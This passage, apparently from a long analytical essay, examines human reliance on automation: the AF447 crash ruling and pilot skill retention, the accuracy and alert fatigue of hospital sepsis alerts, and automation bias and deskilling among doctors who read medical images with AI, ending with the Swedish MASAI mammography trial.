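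The court disagreed with the regulator's severity rating. After the crash, EASA's test pilots tried the failure again in a simulator and confirmed the "major" rating. But a test pilot who knows the probes are about to fail can't be surprised, and surprise seems to have made the crew of AF447 lose control. The court and the BEA also seem to differ on how much time the crew had to recover the aircraft. The court relied on experts who believed recovery was still possible at 35,000 feet.

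The court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to France 24's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). This wording is stronger than the court's own list, where it describes each fault as an indirect but certain contribution to the deaths. The court rejected the defence's argument that only the pilots' errors had caused the crash, but that is compatible with counting the copilot's inputs among the causes, as the BEA did.

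In *Crash du vol AF447*, the pilots' union SNPL welcomed the judgment, saying that the accident could not be reduced to an isolated human error. Air France and Airbus said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, which reviews questions of law. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus points out that the judgment contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' own position at the first trial.

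### Which flying skills fade

AF447 is weak evidence of skill decay, though it is often cited as a case of it. The copilots could not have lost their skill at hand-flying at high altitude, because nobody had trained them in it. Long-haul pilots also get little practice of any kind. The more experienced copilot had flown 204 hours and made nine landings in the previous six months.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of which skills pilots retain. The study started from a 1971 experiment in which pilots stopped flying for four months. Those pilots' hand-eye skills, meaning reading instruments and moving the controls, survived well, but their cognitive skills, such as remembering procedures and keeping track of their position, deteriorated. In an interview with Inside Science, Casner compared the hand-eye skills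 to tying shoes or riding a bike.

The 2014 study tested whether years of using automation have a similar effect. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours, flew a full simulator with different systems switched off. A second pilot carried out their instructions but gave no advice. Some tasks included a missed approach, in which a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away.

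| Kind of skill | Task | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-eye | Stay on course while hand-flying the arrival | 1 in 96 |
| Hand-eye | Keep to the assigned speed while hand-flying a missed approach | 14 in 64 |
| Cognitive | Find the point for starting the missed approach without the navigation computer | 7 in 16 |
| Cognitive | Fly the published heading after that point | 6 in 16 |
| Cognitive | Stay above the minimum altitude on the approach | 3 in 16 |

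The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound, though rusty in places, particularly during the busy missed approach, but their navigation was worse. They still knew how to work the equipment (15 of the 16 could tune a radio beacon), but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Only one of the 16 completed the whole exercise without a navigation error.

In one test resembling AF447, the researchers blocked the sensors so that every airspeed display was wrong, and disabled the messages that would have identified the fault. All 16 pilots noticed a problem and 15 eventually diagnosed it, but 15 also flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Half set it off no more than twice, and the rest between four and 13 times. Unlike the AF447 copilot, 14 pilots responded to the first warning by lowering the nose. Their warning was a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column and is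 harder to miss than a voice warning.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). This fits the idea that pilots keep their cognitive skills by closely following what the automation does. It could also mean that less attentive people do worse at both.

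A more basic weakness is that the researchers tested each pilot only once. Without earlier scores, they can't show how much skill any pilot had lost, or whether some had never been good at these tasks. The difference between the two kinds of skill is more trustworthy, because the same pilots did both sets of tasks and all said they had considerable past training in each.

Hand-flying still depends on practice. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, had 57 Airbus pilots fly an approach and landing without automated guidance, and found that their level of practice and training made a significant difference. An airline therefore has to maintain both its pilots' hand-flying and their ability to diagnose faults. Hand-flying a landing every week may give a pilot no practice at working out why three speed displays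 disagree.

### Training for stalls and surprises

After the crash, Air France gave its Airbus pilots an extra simulator session that included high-altitude flight in alternate law and an approach to a stall. Upset-recovery training, which teaches pilots to prevent and recover from stalls and extreme attitudes, has since become standard. A crash by the US airline Colgan Air less than four months before AF447 had exposed similar weaknesses, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave American airlines until 2019 to train pilots in full stalls, upsets and hand-flying without reliable airspeed.

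In 2009, simulators' flight data covered only normal flight. Beyond that, a simulator could behave differently from the aircraft, and pilots could learn the wrong response. Manufacturers had to extend the data before airlines could safely teach full stalls.

There is little evidence on how well such training carries over to a real emergency. In the 747 study, pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better at any of the three instrument failures than those who didn't. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures. The BEA criticised Air France's exercises for the same thing and recommended adding surprise. An airline could test this cheaply by giving every crew one failure a year that is not in the training booklet and recording how long they take to diagnose it.

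### Scheduled hand-flying

Some airlines now encourage pilots to fly by hand in good weather and quiet airspace. In its 2022 guidance on flightpath management (controlling an aircraft's course, speed and height), the FAA asks airlines for a policy on when pilots should fly by hand. The guidance also covers monitoring and the use of automation, but airlines are not required to follow it.

The wording of such a policy matters because pilots can switch off the autopilot and still follow the flight director. In the 747 study, 11 of the 16 pilots at least sometimes switched off the autopilot for practice, but only two of them also switched off the flight director. The other nine followed its crossbars, which Casner and colleagues think is probably not enough to keep up the skill of reading instruments. A manager who counts only hours with the autopilot off can't tell whether pilots are practising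 that skill.

### Teamwork and incident reports

Crew resource management (CRM) is training in how to divide tasks, share information and challenge a colleague, including the captain. It grew out of a NASA workshop in 1979, after several crashes in which crews had mishandled manageable problems. When AF447 crashed, airlines already gave pilots CRM training throughout their careers, but instructors had no common standard for judging how well crews applied it. Air France has since required captains to name the copilot who will relieve them. That copilot monitors while the other flies. Evaluations of CRM have mostly measured attitudes and behaviour in simulators, because crashes are too rare to show an effect.

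Confidential incident reporting gives airlines and regulators a chance to learn about hazards before they cause a crash. In the United States, pilots have sent reports to NASA since 1976. NASA removes their names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. Other sectors, including health care, have copied the idea. Voluntary reports can't show how common a hazard is, because nobody knows how many people encountered it and didn't report it.

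Air France's crews reported the icing incidents, but many reports lacked the details needed to judge how serious an event had been. The French authority received so many reports, of such varied importance, that it struggled to sort them. The BEA recommended compulsory analysis of what crews did in such incidents as well as what the equipment did. Air France also introduced safety audits in which observers watch ordinary flights to learn which procedures crews skip without consequences.

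### What hand-flying costs

Airlines have good reason to keep automation. Fatal accidents per flight have fallen greatly since the 1970s, while cockpits became much more automated. Jets with flight-envelope protection have also had fewer fatal loss-of-control accidents per flight than the previous generation. But these jets are newer and have better engines and warning systems, so automation doesn't explain the whole difference.

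Pilots may also make more small errors when they practise hand-flying on real flights. During the arrival in the 747 study, pilots missed 4 of 48 speed targets with the autopilot on and 18 of 96 when flying by hand, although the difference was not statistically significant. An airline can keep such errors harmless by choosing when pilots hand-fly. But pilots have to practise diagnosing blocked speed sensors in a simulator, because the airline can't safely block the sensors on a passenger flight, and the airline has to pay for the simulator hours.

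## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Nurses and doctors in many hospitals deal with automated warnings on every shift, whereas airline pilots may never meet a blocked speed sensor outside a simulator. Many of the hospital warnings are about sepsis, a severe response to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in an American hospital had sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

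Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids, and patients who get them promptly are less likely to die. But early signs such as fever and a fast heartbeat also occur in many milder illnesses, so doctors often can't be sure a patient has sepsis until later. If they treated everyone with these signs, many people would get antibiotics they didn't need.

US hospitals also have an administrative reason to look for sepsis. The agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, measures how often they complete a "bundle" of tests and treatments by three- and six-hour deadlines.

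### From a patient's record to an alert

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The first version gave each item in a patient's record a fixed weight and combined the weighted items into a score. The second version, from 2022, combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it.

According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), the second version gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, based on 66 features of the record. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 40 does not mean a 40 per cent chance of sepsis. Each health system chooses a threshold, and when a patient's score rises above it, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment.

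### The Michigan test of 2021

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the first version, covering 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which supported the research. The model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67 per cent, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospitalised patients.

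The researchers also measured discrimination, or how well a model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

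For every 1,000 hospital stays, the figures work out roughly like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 158 | 180 |
| No alert | 44 | 776 | 820 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Only 12 per cent of the alerts were correct, so staff had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. This figure includes each patient only once, so staff who responded to every repeated alert would have had more work.

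Patients without an alert were not much less likely to have sepsis than patients overall. Of the 820 patients without an alert, 44 (5.4 per cent) had sepsis, compared with 6.6 per cent of all patients. A nurse would therefore have been wrong to take the absence of an alert as reassurance. *Deciding with the machine* (Limongi, 2026) gives the example of a new nurse who delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system has not flagged anything.

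### How false alarms wear staff down

A nurse who examines eight flagged patients and finds one case of sepsis learns, correctly, that most alerts are false. Suppose nurses then dismiss half of the alerts without looking at the patient. If they can't tell which alerts are true, the hospital avoids 79 unnecessary examinations per 1,000 stays, but the alerts lead staff to only 11 of the 66 sepsis cases instead of 22. Each dismissal is reasonable on its own, so alert fatigue is hard to cure by telling staff to be more careful.

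Before Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built its own sepsis tool, its alerts for deteriorating patients caused significant alarm fatigue and did not improve outcomes, according to Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. Doctors there also said that on-screen alerts often slowed them down and that they were more likely to ignore such alerts.

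Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, writes that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The paper cited for this figure compares early-warning scores, so it is an odd source for the claim. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't establish alert fatigue, because only about 12 per cent of the alerts in the Michigan test were true.

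### Predicting what doctors already suspect

Epic's and Michigan's results differed largely because they defined sepsis differently. Epic used cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to patients. Billing practices differ between hospitals, and clinicians sometimes miss sepsis altogether.

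The first version also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards can be accurate without adding to what the doctor knows. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that Michigan researchers examined this problem among 77,000 adult patients. Mirugwe gives the model's accuracy as 87 per cent overall but only 53 per cent for predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, which is the relevant figure for a hospital that wants early warnings.

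### What the second version improved

Epic designed its second version to fix these problems, and a hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. It remained fairly accurate, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a blood test for lactate, a possible sign of sepsis.

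To compare the four systems, the researchers chose the threshold at each one that would catch 60 per cent of cases. The results per 1,000 encounters, calculated from the researchers' percentages and rounded, still differ greatly.

| Health system | Threshold | Sepsis cases | True alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 41 | 25 | 160 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 64 | 38 | 110 |
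| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 35 | 21 | 60 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 18 | 11 | 40 |

If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. Each health system had adjusted the model to its own patients, so the same score may not mean the same thing in both places. The model did better where a larger share of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, and worse at the two specialist centres, whose patients tend to have more complicated illnesses.

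Epic also advises hospitals to disregard the model's scores from a patient's first hour if a basic blood count is not yet available. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. This removed 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the table overstates the share of cases the model would catch in the emergency department.

Most of the alerts are still false, though the proportion depends on how they are counted. Tuttle and colleagues tested the unadjusted second version on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, near Boston. When they counted each hospitalisation once, they found six false alerts for every true one. When they assessed the scores hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every true one, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Managers can use the count by hospitalisation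 to estimate how many patients the tool will flag, but staff who respond to alerts during a shift face a ratio closer to the hourly one.

Hospitals often mute alerts for a patient after the first one. Wong and colleagues recommend this because it reduces interruptions, though they note that it can't make an alert more accurate. At Tufts, a simulated eight-hour mute lowered the hourly AUC to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues think that early false alarms were silencing later alerts for patients who were about to develop sepsis. Muting may still be worthwhile, but a hospital should find out how many true alerts it would silence.

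### Decisions made before the first alert

Hospitals commonly introduce sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients, according to Wong and colleagues. Michigan could not have predicted from the vendor's AUC how the first Epic model would perform there. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that performance also varied among other hospitals. It was worse in those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, even though these hospitals have a particular need for a good warning.

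A hospital can test a sepsis alert tool silently by having it score current patients without showing clinicians the results. Tufts was running the second version of Epic's tool this way when it collected its data. After a few months, a hospital can count the true alerts, false alerts and missed cases, and check whether the scores rose before doctors acted. The test doesn't show how clinicians will respond to alerts, but a hospital can use it to avoid launching a tool that would mostly waste staff's time.

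The choice of threshold also determines how much work staff have. If a hospital admits 100 patients a day and its tool performs like the first Epic model at Michigan, the tool will flag 18 of them. If each review takes a nurse ten minutes, nurses will spend three hours to find two cases. If the hospital has not set aside that time, nurses will have to take it from other patients or skip the reviews. A higher threshold would reduce the work, but the tool would miss more cases, so the people who choose the threshold need to know both how many hours the reviews will take and how many cases the tool will miss.

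Someone has to keep checking the tool after launch. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first. The first version had been out of date for three years and did worse than the second at all four health systems that compared them. Some of those organisations may have tested the old version and found it good enough for their patients, but others may have had nobody whose job included asking whether to replace it.

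### Duke's nurses on the telephone

Duke took more than two years to build its own tool, Sepsis Watch, and launched it in the emergency department of its main hospital in November 2018. Because of the earlier alarm fatigue, the designers gave the scores to rapid response nurses instead of sending alerts to the treating doctors. These nurses are specialists who help with deteriorating patients throughout the hospital.

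The nurse on duty watches a tablet that shows every patient in the emergency department as a coloured card. Black means the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis, and red means a high risk. For each black or red card, the nurse reads the patient's record and calls the emergency doctor. If the doctor agrees that the patient probably has sepsis, the nurse monitors the treatment and follows up on anything that is late.

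Before the launch, Duke ran the tool silently for three months. The team agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour and set the threshold with this in mind. Clinical leaders checked the threshold against 50 high-risk cases. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and another seven were at high risk.

A committee of nurses, doctors and administrators received a weekly report on how many patients were flagged and how they were treated. The listed measures did not include cases the tool had missed, although one doctor recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without a call from Sepsis Watch. A separate web page tracked the model's inputs and outputs, which could reveal a broken data feed but not a missed diagnosis.

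The plan left the nurses to work out how to make the calls. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors. To reduce interruptions, nurses grouped several patients from one area into a single call and avoided calling just before a shift change. They asked whether it was a good time and mentioned details from the patient's record to show that they had read it. Some doctors feared that a call could expose them to a malpractice suit if they decided not to treat. Others asked why the tool had flagged a patient, but the nurses couldn't tell them because the tool provided no explanation.

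Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call this "repair work" and say it is often hidden and undervalued. A hospital that copied the software and the threshold but gave its nurses no time for this work would be running a different system.

Having a nurse between the program and the doctors also caused problems. Nurses sometimes waited for more information before calling, which lost some of the time an early warning was supposed to gain. One doctor described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow". Another complained that ordering a blood culture reliably led to a call an hour later. Sepsis Watch, like the first Epic model, used doctors' actions as inputs, so its alerts could repeat what they already suspected. The interviews probably give a favourable picture overall, since four of the 15 interviewees had helped to design the program.

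Duke counted about 8,000 hours of staff time, roughly a year's full-time work for four people, excluding the many students and trainees who helped. Sendak and colleagues do not report whether patients did better. They planned to compare treatment and deaths before and after the launch, but their paper gives only pre-launch figures, such as 62 per cent of sepsis patients receiving antibiotics within three hours. A later review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, mistakenly presents these figures as evidence of improvement.

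### The Johns Hopkins system

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) and studied it at five hospitals over two years. Clinicians received the alerts and entered their evaluation of each patient on a page within the system. The designers had changed the tool in response to clinicians' comments, so that in at least one hospital it raised an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction. This shortens the warning time somewhat to avoid false alarms.

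TREWS raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters, or about 67 per 1,000, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022). That is far fewer than the 180 patients per 1,000 stays that the first Epic model flagged at Michigan, although the comparison is rough because the hospitals had different patients and counted sepsis differently. TREWS caught 82 per cent of sepsis cases. Staff evaluated 73 per cent of all alerts within three hours and 89 per cent overall, so they were not ignoring most of them. They confirmed sepsis in 38 per cent of the alerts they evaluated.

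Mirugwe attributes much of the success of TREWS to involving clinicians in its design. This may be right, and Duke's experience supports it. But Mirugwe acknowledges that TREWS also had different training data, a different definition of sepsis and strong support from its hospitals. Staff may have responded to its alerts mainly because more of them were correct.

### Why prompt confirmation proves little

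In the best-known TREWS result, mortality among sepsis patients whom the system had flagged was 18.7 per cent lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when no one did, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. The researchers did not randomly assign which patients' alerts would be answered promptly, and they described the result as an association, although Mirugwe calls the study a trial.

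The difference could arise even if confirmation had no effect. Suppose the tool flags 100 sepsis patients on quiet shifts and 100 on busy ones. Ten per cent of patients die on quiet shifts and 20 per cent on busy ones, because overworked staff are slower at everything. Staff promptly confirm 80 alerts on quiet shifts but only 20 on busy ones.

Of the 100 patients with prompt confirmation, 12 die (8 from the quiet shifts and 4 from the busy ones). Of the other 100, 18 die (2 from the quiet shifts and 16 from the busy ones). Mortality is a third lower in the first group, although confirming an alert had no effect on any patient. The Johns Hopkins researchers tried to adjust for as many such factors as they could, but an adjustment can only use what the hospital recorded, and few medical records show how many other patients a nurse had that hour.

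Both groups had alerts, so the comparison is between quick and slow responses. It also can't show, whatever adjustments are made, how patients would have done in a hospital without the tool, where some doctors would have recognised sepsis just as early.

### Do alerts save lives?

Studies that compare care with and without alerts come closer to answering this. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, pooled 18 studies that reported deaths and found that the risk of death was 19 per cent lower with an alert system, with an uncertainty range of 9 to 29 per cent. If 15 in 100 patients would otherwise have died, that would mean about three fewer deaths per 100 patients. Admissions to intensive care did not clearly change.

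Such results can be misleading if hospitals introduce alerts alongside other improvements, as they often do. At the University of California San Diego, for example, nurses received a new sepsis alert and decided whether to call a doctor, which they did about 55 per cent of the time. Deaths fell after the launch, and patients whose nurses passed on the alert were more likely to get timely antibiotics. But *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) also says the project may have made staff more aware of sepsis generally. Nurses may also have passed on the most convincing cases, which doctors would have treated quickly anyway.

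Random assignment deals with much of this. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 systematic review, covered 11 studies, only three of which measured effects on real care. One of the three was a randomised trial at a single hospital in Thailand, where 68 per cent of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60 per cent under ordinary care. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment. Whether it also saves lives depends on how many of those patients needed the antibiotics that much sooner.

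Wong and colleagues' 2026 study was not designed to show whether the second Epic model reduces deaths. A health system that still uses the first version in a dozen hospitals could learn more by switching them to the new version one at a time, in random order, and comparing deaths and unnecessary antibiotics in the hospitals that had switched with those still waiting. This would show whether the new version is better than the old one, but not whether either is better than no alert.

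## Doctors reading medical images with AI

AI tools mark suspicious spots or suggest diagnoses while radiologists, pathologists and endoscopists are already examining an image. In experiments, these doctors have often followed wrong advice, even though they can check it by looking at the same image again. They should therefore find wrong advice easier to reject than nurses and doctors do when a sepsis alert comes, usually while they are busy with something else. In the largest trial of AI in cancer screening, however, radiologists found more cancers with the tool than without it.

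### Wrong marks and missing marks

Radiologists grade mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, on a standard scale called BI-RADS. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the product would seem credible. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

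| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups did about equally well, so a manager who saw only those cases would think a beginner was as good as a specialist. The inexperienced group had 11 radiologists, who had been reading mammograms for five months on average, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

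These percentages don't show how often radiologists follow wrong advice at work. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that tools in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the radiologists' answers. The percentages also compare mammograms that had right suggestions with different mammograms that had wrong ones. If the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to grade, the radiologists would have made some of these errors without any advice.

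*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this problem because its nine readers judged the same brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) where there was none. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Experience seems to have protected readers better here than in the mammography experiment, though 30 readings per group are too few to rule out a small effect on very experienced readers.

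A tool can also mislead by leaving a cancer unmarked. Taib and colleagues (2026), whose experiment Sánchez describes, tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service as they read 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test, so the result is again evidence of a weakness rather than a measure of harm in clinics.

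### Pathologists against the clock

In the 2026 study of pathology experts, Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI program that made its own mistakes. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The program was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. For half the images, the experts had to answer within ten seconds.

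The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of 560 estimates, an expert crossed that threshold to agree with the AI. These changes corrected 29 wrong answers and made 38 right answers wrong. The experts' average error still fell with the AI, from about 14 percentage points to about 12, because an estimate can become more accurate without crossing the threshold. A laboratory that needs to know only whether a sample qualifies for the test might therefore benefit less from this program than its average accuracy suggests.

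The experts gave up right answers equally often with and without a ten-second countdown, 19 times in 280 in each condition. But when they did, their final estimates were off by 28 points with the countdown and by 19 without it. They also gave the AI's number slightly more weight under time pressure. With so few cases, the equal counts are weak evidence that time pressure is harmless, and a countdown differs from the pressure of a long list of patients.

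Experts with more experience relied less on the AI. Experts who were more confident in their AI-assisted answers relied on it more, so a department can't treat a doctor's confidence as a sign that the doctor has checked the AI's advice.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI tools raise this rate by marking possible growths on the screen. Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which it rose from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent and from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent. Neither trial measured how many patients later developed cancer.

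Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), researchers in Poland, studied how 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres performed without AI after they had begun to use it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. The share of examinations in which the endoscopists found adenomas fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second period.

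The fall in the detection rate may have had causes other than AI. It remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Without that adjustment, a modest change in who came for an examination could have explained it, because patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma, according to HMP Global Learning Network, and men had 1.8 times the odds. But the patients or the seasons may have differed in other ways. The endoscopists may also have been busier in the second period, and a hurried doctor may find fewer adenomas. The 648 examinations don't show how busy the endoscopists were, because they leave out those done with AI in the same months.

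A comment that Scimex quotes called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". That is too strong for a comparison of two three-month periods. Even if AI caused the fall in detection rates, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to lose skill, especially as airline pilots kept most of their hand-flying skill through years of automation. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance. Endoscopists who are used to AI help may search less actively without it. If so, they might recover quickly once they worked without AI. Showing this would require detection rates over a longer period.

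Later evidence is limited and mixed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in *Endoscopy*, calls a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal. Sánchez searched the literature in July and August 2026 and identified only the Polish study as direct evidence of lost skill in doctors who use AI. He selected the studies by himself and did not aim to find them all, so he may have missed other direct evidence.

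Suppose the fall is real, and endoscopists' detection rate drops by 6 percentage points when they work without AI. If AI adds 9 points when they use it, as in the less favourable of the two trials, a centre finds more adenomas overall once it uses AI in more than 40 per cent of examinations. These figures come from different hospitals, so the result is only a rough guide. A centre that used AI for every patient would not notice the loss until the equipment failed or an endoscopist moved to a hospital without it.

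### How the Swedish trial divided the work

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening, but radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could identify the mammograms that needed only one reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual double reading or to a new procedure. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

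1. An AI program gives the examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads examinations that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10.
3. The radiologist can see the score, but first reads the images without any marks on them.
4. If the score is 8 or higher, the radiologist then turns on marks that show suspicious spots.
5. The radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, or refers a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

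The program also flagged about 1 per cent of examinations as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false. The program failed to analyse the examinations of 342 women, and these had the usual double reading.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported how many cancers the radiologists found and how much reading they did. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and either before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

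| | With AI | Usual double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists using AI found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings, and the number of healthy women called back for tests barely rose. This is much stronger evidence than the experiments give, because the women were real patients and were randomly assigned to a procedure.

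The result for interval cancers is less certain than some accounts imply. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents it as a 12 per cent reduction, but the uncertainty range runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and narrowly did so.

The two groups also differed by 76 in cancers found at screening but by only 11 in interval cancers. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Some would have turned up at a later screening, and finding them sooner may help. Others might never have harmed anyone, and treating them would do more harm than good. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive cancers that are most likely to be harmless, which is reassuring. But none of the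 trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer.

### How detection can rise while readers follow errors

The radiologists in MASAI often rejected the AI's advice. They recalled only 39 per cent of the women whose examinations it had flagged as extra high risk, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. They also recalled nearly the same number of healthy women with and without AI. Both findings suggest that the AI didn't lead them to make many extra commission errors. Omission errors are harder to see, and a rise in total detection can hide them.

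Suppose that 100 women have cancer and that radiologists working alone would find 71 of the cancers. Suppose also that, as in the eye-tracking experiment, radiologists using a tool find 80 per cent of the cancers it marks but only 39 per cent of those it leaves unmarked.

| Cancers found | Tool that marks 90 and misses 10 | Tool that marks 70 and misses 30 |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool, among marked cancers | 72 | 56 |
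| With the tool, among unmarked cancers | 4 | 12 |
| With the tool, in total | 76 | 68 |
| Without the tool | 71 | 71 |

With the better tool, the radiologists find five more cancers in total than they would alone, although they miss three unmarked ones that they would otherwise have found. With the worse tool, they behave in the same way and find three fewer than they would alone. Higher detection therefore does not prove that radiologists catch the tool's mistakes. The tool may just make few mistakes, and it could make more with another hospital's patients or equipment.

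In MASAI, omission errors would be most likely among women with low AI scores. The first analysis, by Lång and colleagues, included 30,464 women whose examinations scored between 1 and 7 and were read by one radiologist. Radiologists found six cancers among them, about one for every 5,000 examinations. At 50 examinations an hour, the speed that Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would read for about 100 hours to find one cancer, knowing that the program had rated these women low-risk. Bainbridge put the limit of effective visual attention at about half an hour when so little happens. A screening department could check for this problem by sorting its interval cancers by AI score.

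### When to show the AI's opinion

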